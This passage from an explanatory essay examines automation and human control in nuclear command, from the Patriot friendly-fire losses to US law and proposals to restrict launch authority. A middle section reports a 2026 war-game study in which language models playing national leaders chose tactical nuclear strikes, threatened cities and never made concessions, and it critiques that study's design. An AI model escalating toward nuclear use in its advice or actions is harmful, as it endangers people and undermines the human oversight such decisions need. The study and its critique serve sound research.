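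1. Electromagnetic interference made the radar report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters wanted to prepare for a possible shot and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."
3. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready.
4. The interceptor looked for the missile with its own seeker and found a US Navy F-18 instead. It destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot.

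The officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. He controlled the step that released the weapon, but he thought he was only getting ready. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not stopped the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Army's batteries went to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks, and would have had to work fairly autonomously to respond to them in time, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. But Iraq launched only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, according to a Defense Science Board investigation reported by SpaceNews. If a system mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would flag about four friendly aircraft along with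 the nine real missiles.

A person who knew something about the war could have allowed for this. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that coalition forces controlled the skies, so almost any aircraft had to be American or British. But the crews had learned to trust the software. They also had little or no contact with the radar planes that were tracking friendly aircraft, according to MIT Technology Review. The officers who doubted the Moon alarm in 1960, by contrast, could draw on outside knowledge.

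Hawley had warned about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the losses, the Army increased oversight of decisions to fire and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But similar mistakes happened in later tests, especially when crews faced situations they had not practised.

### How approval becomes a formality

Pentagon rules already required "positive human control" of systems like the Patriot. Hawley writes that in practice this could mean little more than "a warm body" at the controls. The same could happen in a nuclear command post without anyone deciding to remove the human:

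1. Software turns the sensor data into a single conclusion, so the officer sees a missile on the screen and not the signals behind it.
2. The software is right for years, and officers get out of the habit of checking it.
3. A warning arrives, and checking the original data would take longer than the time available.
4. The software offers a response along with the warning, so the officer only has to answer yes or no.
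5. Approving means following the procedure, while refusing requires a reason. All the officer's evidence comes from the software, so he has no reason to give.

The system still cannot act without him, so he is formally in the loop. But his approval no longer provides a second opinion.

A small formula shows how much protection this takes away. Let *m* be the chance that the software mistakes a harmless event for an attack, and *h* the chance that a person who checks independently makes the same mistake. Let *c* be the share of cases in which the person just copies the software. The chance that both accept the false alarm is:

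*m* × (*c* + (1 − *c*)*h*)

Suppose *m* and *h* are both 10%. If the person always checks, he and the software will both accept only 1% of these events. That rises to 1.9% if he copies the software one time in ten, 5.5% if he copies it half the time, and 10% if he always copies it, which is the same as having no person at all. Adding more officers would not help if they all copied the same screen.

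After the Patriot losses, an American general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very bad at watching a machine that almost never fails, and that it is unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably. Longer training with difficult cases helps, but crews also need enough time in the job to become experts.

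### AI models in a simulated nuclear crisis

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, tested how large language models behave in a nuclear crisis. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

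On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and chose its actual one, which could be different. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Both sides moved at the same time.

| Model | Share of its games reaching the level of tactical nuclear use or higher | Share reaching the level of threats against cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
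|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Twice, both through simulated accidents |

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated only a quarter of the time after a nuclear threat or strike.

The most important result for a faster nuclear order is that GPT-5.2 escalated further in games with a deadline. Without one, it was cautious and lost all four of its games against the other models. With one, it won six of eight, and its typical peak of escalation rose from moving nuclear weapons forward to threatening all-out war. Payne concludes that testers should not assume a model that shows restraint in one time frame will do so in another. His evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the games with deadlines also had different stories,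 some with much higher stakes. To isolate the effect of the deadline, he would have to run the same story with and without it.

The models also misjudged each other. In one game, GPT-5.2 had held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would stay below the nuclear threshold. GPT-5.2 then chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war. People make the same mistake when they expect an opponent to keep behaving as before.

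Language models were escalating conflicts in war games before 2026. Payne cites a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in which several earlier models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. In another study, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected the models. This study is more useful than Payne's for comparing people with machines, because Payne's games had no human players.

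### How the game rewarded escalation

Newspapers and websites reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games. His paper gives this figure both for tactical nuclear use and for games in which both sides made nuclear threats or preparations. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it only for threats. The count of nuclear use may also be too high, because it appears to include every option above a certain point on the ladder, and two of those options are only threats to attack cities.

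The scoring rewarded aggression, because a player who chose a more aggressive action than its opponent gained territory, and a big enough lead ended the game. A model could therefore launch an all-out nuclear attack and win before the other side could retaliate. A real leader would have to expect retaliation from surviving submarines. *AI goes nuclear war game study raises hard questions about machine judgment* (2026) reports that a researcher at RAND also questioned whether the design encouraged escalation.

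Some of the prompts also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, both sides read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation." The podcast Harvest of Mars called this "basically baiting the AI". Gemini deliberately chose all-out war only once, in this scenario. The prompts also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and given to dramatic gestures, so a model that played him erratically may have been following its instructions. Payne replies that the models behaved differently even when given the same instructions, and that each kept its style when it changed sides. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it does not show how often any of them would escalate under more neutral instructions.

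*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the online forum LessWrong, focuses on the simulated accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would replace its choice with one up to three steps higher. At 10%, a model that took ten such actions would have a 65% chance of at least one accident. There were 46 accidents in the 21 games, and they caused two of the three all-out wars.

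Payne sensibly wanted to test how the models would deal with miscommunication and technical failure, but every accident in his game made the conflict worse. Many real accidents would stop an order from getting through, as when a squadron in Wyoming lost contact with its missiles in 2010. Payne's paper clearly reports that accidents caused GPT-5.2's two all-out wars, but it also describes the model as willing to go that far. The critic is right that these claims are inconsistent.

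The sample is also small. Claude never chose all-out war in its 14 games, but if each game were an independent test, its true rate could still be as high as about 19%. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to be confident about all the findings, and that newer models may behave differently. The study had not been peer reviewed when it came out, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

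Even a perfect version of this game would not measure the reliability of a warning system. A warning system has to determine whether an attack is taking place, but Payne's prompts told the models what was happening and asked how to respond. A model told to expect a first strike had no radar data to check that warning against. To test a warning system, engineers would need sensor data from events with known causes, including equipment faults, and would have to count how often the system missed an attack or reported one that was not there.

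The games are more relevant to software that recommends a response. Payne writes that "no one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions", but he expects AI to help assess crises. If a model's advice depends this much on how someone describes the situation, an official who tells it the missiles are about to be lost could get a more aggressive recommendation than one who mentions the submarines.

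### Comparing human and machine error

People make serious mistakes that a machine might prevent. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Unlike in the Patriot losses, trusting the machine would have saved lives.

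Machines also have clear advantages, since they do not get bored or frightened and can handle many targets at once. Hawley still supports highly automatic defence against a large missile attack, because people could not keep up. That argument does not carry over to an automatic nuclear response, because an interceptor has to hit a missile before it lands, while retaliation can come later.

Machines also make different kinds of mistakes from people. Every copy of a program repeats the same mistakes, and these tend to occur in unusual or ambiguous situations, which is why Hawley calls automated systems "brittle". The false warnings of 1979 and 1980 were mistakes of this kind, and people recognised that they were false because the data did not make sense.

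Software could help people check whether an alarm is false. In June 1980, a simple program could have compared what the screens showed with the sensor data and immediately reported that no sensor had detected a missile. According to the War on the Rocks article about using AI to prevent accidental nuclear war, people averted past confrontations by proposing other explanations for an alarm. An AI system could list such explanations and show which data would rule each one out. The LessWrong critic suggests AI systems that could veto an escalation but never start one.

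A veto could also block a response to a real attack. Suppose the officers and the software each wrongly accept 5% of false alarms and fail to recognise 5% of real attacks in time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If both had to agree before a launch under attack, they would accept only 1 false alarm in 400, compared with 1 in 20 for the officers alone. But they would also miss almost 10% of real attacks, up from 5%. The veto is worthwhile if the president can still retaliate after the first explosions, and much less so if he cannot.

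It may therefore be best for software to raise doubts that people must resolve. To test this, researchers would need to give the same mixture of real and false warnings to officers, to software, and to officers using the software. They would also need to count both the real warnings dismissed and the false ones accepted, and let the officers work in teams, as they do at NORAD.

### When people break the rules

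Nathan Orlando argues in the journal *Survival* that people have prevented disaster by departing from nuclear procedure. If he is right, replacing them with a machine that always followed its instructions would remove an important safeguard. CNAS's *The critical human element in the machine age of warfare* (2017) makes a similar point about Petrov, although officers above him could also have recognized the false alarm.

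The main objection is that this record has no comparison group. The famous cases are the ones in which someone used his own judgement and things turned out well. The duty officers who handled almost all the possible threats in the Senate's count were doing their normal jobs, and their names are forgotten. Breaking the rules can also be dangerous without helping to prevent a war, as when missile crews used to nap in violation of the two-person rule.

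A more serious problem with learning from these cases is that every warning of a nuclear attack on the United States or the Soviet Union has been false. Even an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would have been right each time. The record therefore cannot show how many real attacks the people who doubted these warnings would have missed.

Orlando's argument is strongest for faults that no one has foreseen, because neither a written procedure nor a program based on it will have a rule for them. A person can at least notice that something is odd and call someone. That is a reason to give officers the time and authority to question a warning without breaking any rules.

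## Rules on human control and proposals to slow the order down

Anyone who proposes automating part of a nuclear order must account for one American law and several promises to keep people in control. These cover different steps, and none defines human control in detail. Other proposals would slow the order down by adding people or time. Most aim to restrain the president rather than a machine, but they too depend on who should be able to stop a launch.

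### What Congress has enacted

Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025 became law on 23 December 2024. CustomsMobile, a website that copies the US Code, reproduces the key passage. Congress declared it American policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and it named three areas of concern:

1. "the functionality of weapons systems", or how the weapons themselves work;
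2. "the validation of communications from command authorities", which would include a crew's check of a launch message;
3. "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons.

In the passage about "positive human actions," Congress referred to actions in carrying out the president's decision, which more naturally means steps that follow the decision than the decision itself. The passage therefore bears most directly on designs that would send an order to the weapons without a command post or crews. A defender of such a design could still argue that the president's own tap on a screen is a positive human action.

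The section is a weak restraint. Congress wrote "should not" rather than "may not", and it attached no penalty, required test or spending limit. Courts do not usually treat policy statements like this as enforceable duties. The encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control* overstates the section's force by describing it as a mandate.

In the opening part of *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, Congress welcomed AI as a way to strengthen early warning and communications and to make planning more efficient, provided that people took "particular care" over security. It did not ask for a person at every step of warning and planning. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, reads it the same way in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, explaining that AI may be used in early warning while people keep the final authorisation.

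Senator Kirsten Gillibrand has proposed broader rules. A U.S. Senate draft bill (2026) from her office lists nuclear command and support for urgent military decisions among "high-consequence" uses of AI, so it would cover software that advises officers as well as software that acts. She is also behind some of the AI provisions that Congress debated for the 2026 defence bill, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but that debate was about military AI in general.

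### What the executive branch has promised

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review's promise of a human in the loop goes further than the law because it also covers warning and advice. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* quotes the full sentence, which applies "in all cases" and to decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. Under it, a computer could neither start a strike nor call one off by itself.

This promise is executive policy, so a president can drop it without asking Congress. The 2022 review is still the most recent formal one, as the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group, notes in *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). But Colby has called the 2018 review sufficient, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and that review did not mention AI directly.

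The Trump administration has nevertheless repeated the promise. An American diplomat restated it almost word for word in October 2025, according to *Nuclear command and control*. In May 2026 the administration told other governments that it would keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions", according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The 2026 version leaves out the words "all actions critical to". This may only be an abbreviation, but someone who wanted more automation could argue that one person somewhere in the process was now enough.

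The Pentagon made a much narrower statement in February 2026, when a senior defence official told The Washington Post that policy still required a "human in the loop on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons". The official added that no policy under consideration would "put this decision in the hands of AI". The Post reported this in an article on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which objected to the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the article, as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026).

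Taken alone, the official's words do not cover warning, advice or the sending of an order. Trump also spoke only about the decision itself when he told *Time* magazine in April that he would not let AI make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America (2026).

The difference matters more as the military uses more AI. In its 2025 statement to Congress, STRATCOM said it still hoped to adopt machine learning. In March 2026 its commander said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped to interpret large streams of data. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, quoted the remark in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The remark does not show that AI now assesses missile warnings, because STRATCOM has many other tasks. But Kimball worries that faster work could weaken oversight of the plans as well as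 the decision, and a promise about the decision alone would not prevent that.

### What other governments have agreed to

On 16 November 2024 Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a change for China. In June the White House had said that Beijing would not match the American policy, according to The Washington Times (2024). But the two leaders made a political statement, not a treaty, and neither side can inspect the other's computers to check compliance.

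Britain and France joined the United States in making the wider promise in August 2022, in a paper for a review conference of the Nonproliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States also endorsed a document from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea that repeated the promise in nearly the same words.

Russia told the treaty's 2026 conference that human judgement plays a "decisive role" in its nuclear forces. In 2024, however, it had opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. China wrote in a 2025 policy paper that people must take ultimate responsibility for weapons systems. India and Pakistan have also endorsed human control, but the Arms Control Association lists no such statement by Israel or North Korea. As of July 2026, the association knew of no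 agreed definitions and no active talks between the major nuclear powers on how to apply the principle.

Mexico and other countries proposed a United Nations resolution calling for human control and oversight of the systems that govern nuclear weapons. The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted it by 115 votes to eight, with the United States and other nuclear powers voting against, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*. Such General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments. The American vote does not show that the United States has abandoned its own policy, which it restated in May 2026.

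| Commitment | Status | Covers warning and advice? | Covers the decision? | Covers carrying out the order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Executive policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Political statement | No | Yes | No |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | Law, but only a statement of policy | No, and it encourages AI in warning | Only by implication | Yes |
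| UN committee resolution | Recommendation that the United States opposed | In general terms | In general terms | In general terms |
| Pentagon statement, February 2026 | Policy, as told to a newspaper | No | Yes | No |
| US report to the treaty conference, May 2026 | Policy, as told to other governments | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Four questions to ask about human control

The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop helps little with nuclear orders. It covers weapons that need an operator to select and authorise specific targets, but an officer at NORAD has to judge whether a warning is real. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. A reader could assess a particular design by first asking who can stop the order, what that person knows, how long they have, and what happens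 if they do not answer.

The table applies these questions to the direct link, in which the president would send an order from a secure device straight to the missiles.

| Question | Present procedure | Direct link |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the order once the president has given it? | Officers at the command post, or the crews if enough of them refuse | No one, unless the designers add a way to cancel |
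| What do they know? | The officers know the warning data; the crews know only the plan and the codes | Advisers may know that something is wrong but cannot act on it |
| How long do they have? | About three minutes for land-based missiles | Seconds, apart from the time the missile itself needs to launch |
| What happens if no one answers? | Usually no launch, because people have to send the message and turn the keys | No launch if the president does nothing, but a launch if he acts and everyone else is silent |

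The direct link has one advantage over Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, because it would not launch a strike if the president were asleep, dead or undecided.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that an officer who defers too much to AI can end up watching a decision rather than making it, so an assessor should check whether the officer can see the original sensor data. War on the Rocks similarly points out that stopping AI from taking independent control of nuclear weapons does little to prevent unintended launches.

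The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* explains that the time available could range from minutes to weeks. An assessor should therefore test each check against the shortest deadline that would ever apply to it.

People can easily overlook what happens when no one answers. Suppose the designers of a direct link add the STRATCOM commander as a safeguard. They could make the missiles wait until he approves, or let them launch unless he cancels within two minutes. To use invented numbers, suppose he fails to answer 20% of the time, perhaps because the line is down, and makes the wrong choice in 10% of the cases where he does answer.

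| Design | Chance that a mistaken order goes through | Chance that a justified order fails |
|---|---|---|
| Launch only if he approves | 8% | 28% |
| Launch unless he cancels | 28% | 8% |

The same commander, with the same judgement, would stop far more mistakes if a launch required his approval than if he could only cancel it. The difference comes entirely from the 20% of cases in which he does not answer. Requiring his approval favours the "never" half of the always/never requirement, while letting him cancel a launch favours "always". A proposal that specifies only "human oversight" could mean either arrangement.

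The direct link would fully satisfy the Pentagon's February statement, because the president would still decide. It fits much less well with Section 1638 and the 2022 promise, which both cover carrying out an order. The February statement is the narrowest version of the policy, so it is not enough on its own to judge whether a design is acceptable.

People outside the programme would also need a way to check the answers. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes that military officials report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, and that independent auditors examine those tools. Secrecy would limit what the auditors could publish, but those with security clearances could still test a design and report to Congress.

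### Requiring approval from Congress

Knight-Boyle cites a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike. Most proposals to change that authority concern a president who wants to use nuclear weapons before an adversary does.

Senator Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have proposed requiring Congress to approve a nuclear first strike. Markey's version, the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, would bar spending on such a strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Its sponsors argue that using nuclear weapons first would be a major act of war and that the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to declare war.

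The bill's main practical effect would be to make an unauthorised first strike clearly illegal, though it would not put a new lock on any weapon. The officers on the call with the president would have a much firmer reason to refuse than they do now, when they have to judge necessity and proportionality themselves.

The bill defines first use broadly, to include any nuclear attack that the president orders before the defence secretary and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to him that "there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States or its allies. If missiles still in the air do not count as a strike, the bill would also prohibit launch under attack, although its supporters usually present it as a limit on starting a war. That prohibition would protect against false alarms but take away an option that presidents have kept for decades.

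Knight-Boyle doubts that the line between first use and retaliation would be clear enough in practice. She also notes that presidents often use force without a declaration of war, and that restricting a president's choices during a war could raise serious constitutional problems. A president who believed an enemy was about to launch might not have time to call Congress together.

It is unsettled whether the Constitution lets Congress limit the president's power to launch nuclear weapons. In *Can Congress Limit the President’s Power to Launch Nuclear Weapons?*, Stephen Mulligan, a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, thinks Congress could probably end the production of nuclear weapons by refusing to pay for it, but he is much less sure that it could limit the president's control of existing weapons. Supporters of presidential power say such limits would interfere with the commander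 in chief's tactical decisions, according to a summary of the paper. But Jeremy Stone, then president of the Federation of American Scientists, argued in 1984 that a president's first use of nuclear weapons was already unlawful, as the federation recalled in *President’s Power to Use Nuclear Weapons* (2017).

A court might never decide who is right. Judges have often dismissed disputes between Congress and the president over war powers without ruling on the main issue, according to a passage from Mulligan's paper quoted by the library blog mplgovinfo (2017). The officers on the call would then have to act without knowing whether the law was valid.

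Neither version of the bill has made progress. The last action on the Senate bill was its referral to committee in January 2025, according to a March 2026 record by BillTrack50. The House version was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*. Markey also drafted the limit as an amendment, *Restriction on First-Use Nuclear Strikes* (2025), to the 2026 defence bill. Dumbacher thinks such legislation is unlikely to move forward in the current political climate. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

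### Requiring other officials to certify the order

Representative Scott Peters's bill would give a cabinet member, rather than Congress as a whole, a role in the decision. The defence secretary would have to certify to congressional leaders, no more than seven days before a first strike, that it was "valid and legal", according to Peters's office. The secretary could sign the certificate minutes before the launch, so the bill would not impose a waiting period. He could also sign it six days before the launch, when the facts might have been quite different.

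The bill has several exceptions. According to Congress.wiki's *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* (2025), the certificate would not be necessary in three situations:

1. Congress has declared war.
2. A nuclear attack has already hit the United States or a listed ally.
3. American systems have detected an incoming missile aimed at the United States or a listed ally.

The exception for incoming missiles addresses the objection that certification would delay a response to an attack. The bill would help when a president wants to start a nuclear war, but because of this exception, a convincing false alarm, such as one caused by a computer fault, would remove the check. The bill was still in committee in September 2026, according to PolicySoup.

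Betts and Waxman propose that two officials certify a nuclear strike order. The defence secretary would confirm that the order really came from the president, and the attorney general would confirm that it was legal. Either could name someone else to do this. The rule would not apply "under conditions of enemy attack".

Bringing in the attorney general helps because the officers who now judge an order are not lawyers. Naming substitutes would also make delays much less likely. If each official had a 10% chance of being out of reach, an order that needed both would be held up 19% of the time. If each had one substitute who was equally easy to reach, this would fall to about 2%, as long as no single failure cut off several of them together. Since the rule would not apply during an attack, any delay would usually be in starting a war, which is much easier to accept than a failure to retaliate.

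Knight-Boyle objects to both plans mainly because they would effectively let unelected officials veto an elected president's decision. Officials would also have to agree on whether an attack was under way before they knew whether the rule applied, and that argument could confuse the people carrying out the order. She is even more critical of general calls for a second person to approve every launch. That person might be dead or unreachable, or might disagree with the president, leaving the country unable to respond.

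A defence secretary is also not fully independent, because the president chose him and can dismiss him. Requiring his signature might do little to stop a determined president, but it would at least slow one acting on impulse.

A president could adopt a certification rule without Congress, but his successor could just as easily cancel it. Knight-Boyle thinks no president is likely to limit his own power. When senators asked Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon policy official, whether he could imagine a limit that would not weaken deterrence, he replied, "I think hard cases make bad law."

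### Taking missiles off alert

To give the president more time, Perry and Collina propose taking the land-based missiles off alert, so that they could not launch within minutes, and ending the option to launch on warning. They argue that deterrence does not require an immediate response, and that a president with more time is less likely to start a war by mistake. Unlike the certification bills, these changes would protect against a false alarm that had fooled everyone on the call.

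Weaver has two objections, the first of which is technical. Engineers designed the Minuteman guidance system to run all the time, and he says it "fairly frequently" fails to start properly when crews switch it back on after maintenance. If the United States switched off the whole force, no one would know how many missiles would restart or how long that would take.

He also fears that if the United States and Russia took their missiles off alert, each would rush to put them back on alert when war seemed possible. Whichever country finished first might be tempted to strike before the other was ready. He thinks keeping the missiles on alert all the time is more stable.

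The technical objection is a strong argument against switching off the Minuteman III, but not against a rule that forbids launch on warning. The guidance systems could stay on while the president and STRATCOM agreed never to fire before a nuclear explosion. However, a frightened president could abandon the rule in seconds, and Russia could not verify it. The danger of a race is also real, but each side has less to gain from winning it because surviving submarines could retaliate even after the silos were destroyed.

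Dumbacher describes a compromise called "decide under attack". The president would choose a response while the missiles were in flight but order the military to carry it out at a set time later, leaving time to cancel if the attack turned out to be a false alarm. She thinks the military is unlikely to adopt this because it could weaken deterrence and worry allies. The plan would also need a rule for what happens if the president dies before the set time. If the order still took effect, killing the president would not prevent retaliation, but someone else would need the authority to cancel a mistaken order.

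Feaver would instead use missile defence to gain time. If interceptors could destroy the incoming missiles, the president could consult his advisers before responding. Knight-Boyle objects that a defence against a large attack would be extremely difficult and expensive. Russia and China could also overwhelm it by building more missiles, and both already cite American defences as a reason for developing new weapons.

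### Fisher's volunteer

In a 1981 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor known for his work on negotiation, suggested a stranger way to slow a president down. The code needed for a nuclear strike would sit in a capsule next to a volunteer's heart. The volunteer would stay near the president and carry a large knife, and the president would have to kill him to get the code.

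Fisher wanted the president to understand what one death meant before ordering millions. He thought technical language and distance made it too easy not to. By his account, friends at the Pentagon were appalled. They told him that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgement, so he might never order a strike.

Their objection is reasonable if deterrence depends on an enemy believing that the president would retaliate. Fisher argued that a president who could not kill one person might not be fit to decide whether to kill millions. No government could adopt the plan anyway, because it would require the president to kill an innocent person even when a strike was lawful.

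The capsule would also not make a warning more accurate. A president who believed a false alarm might think he was killing one person to save millions, and then launch by mistake.
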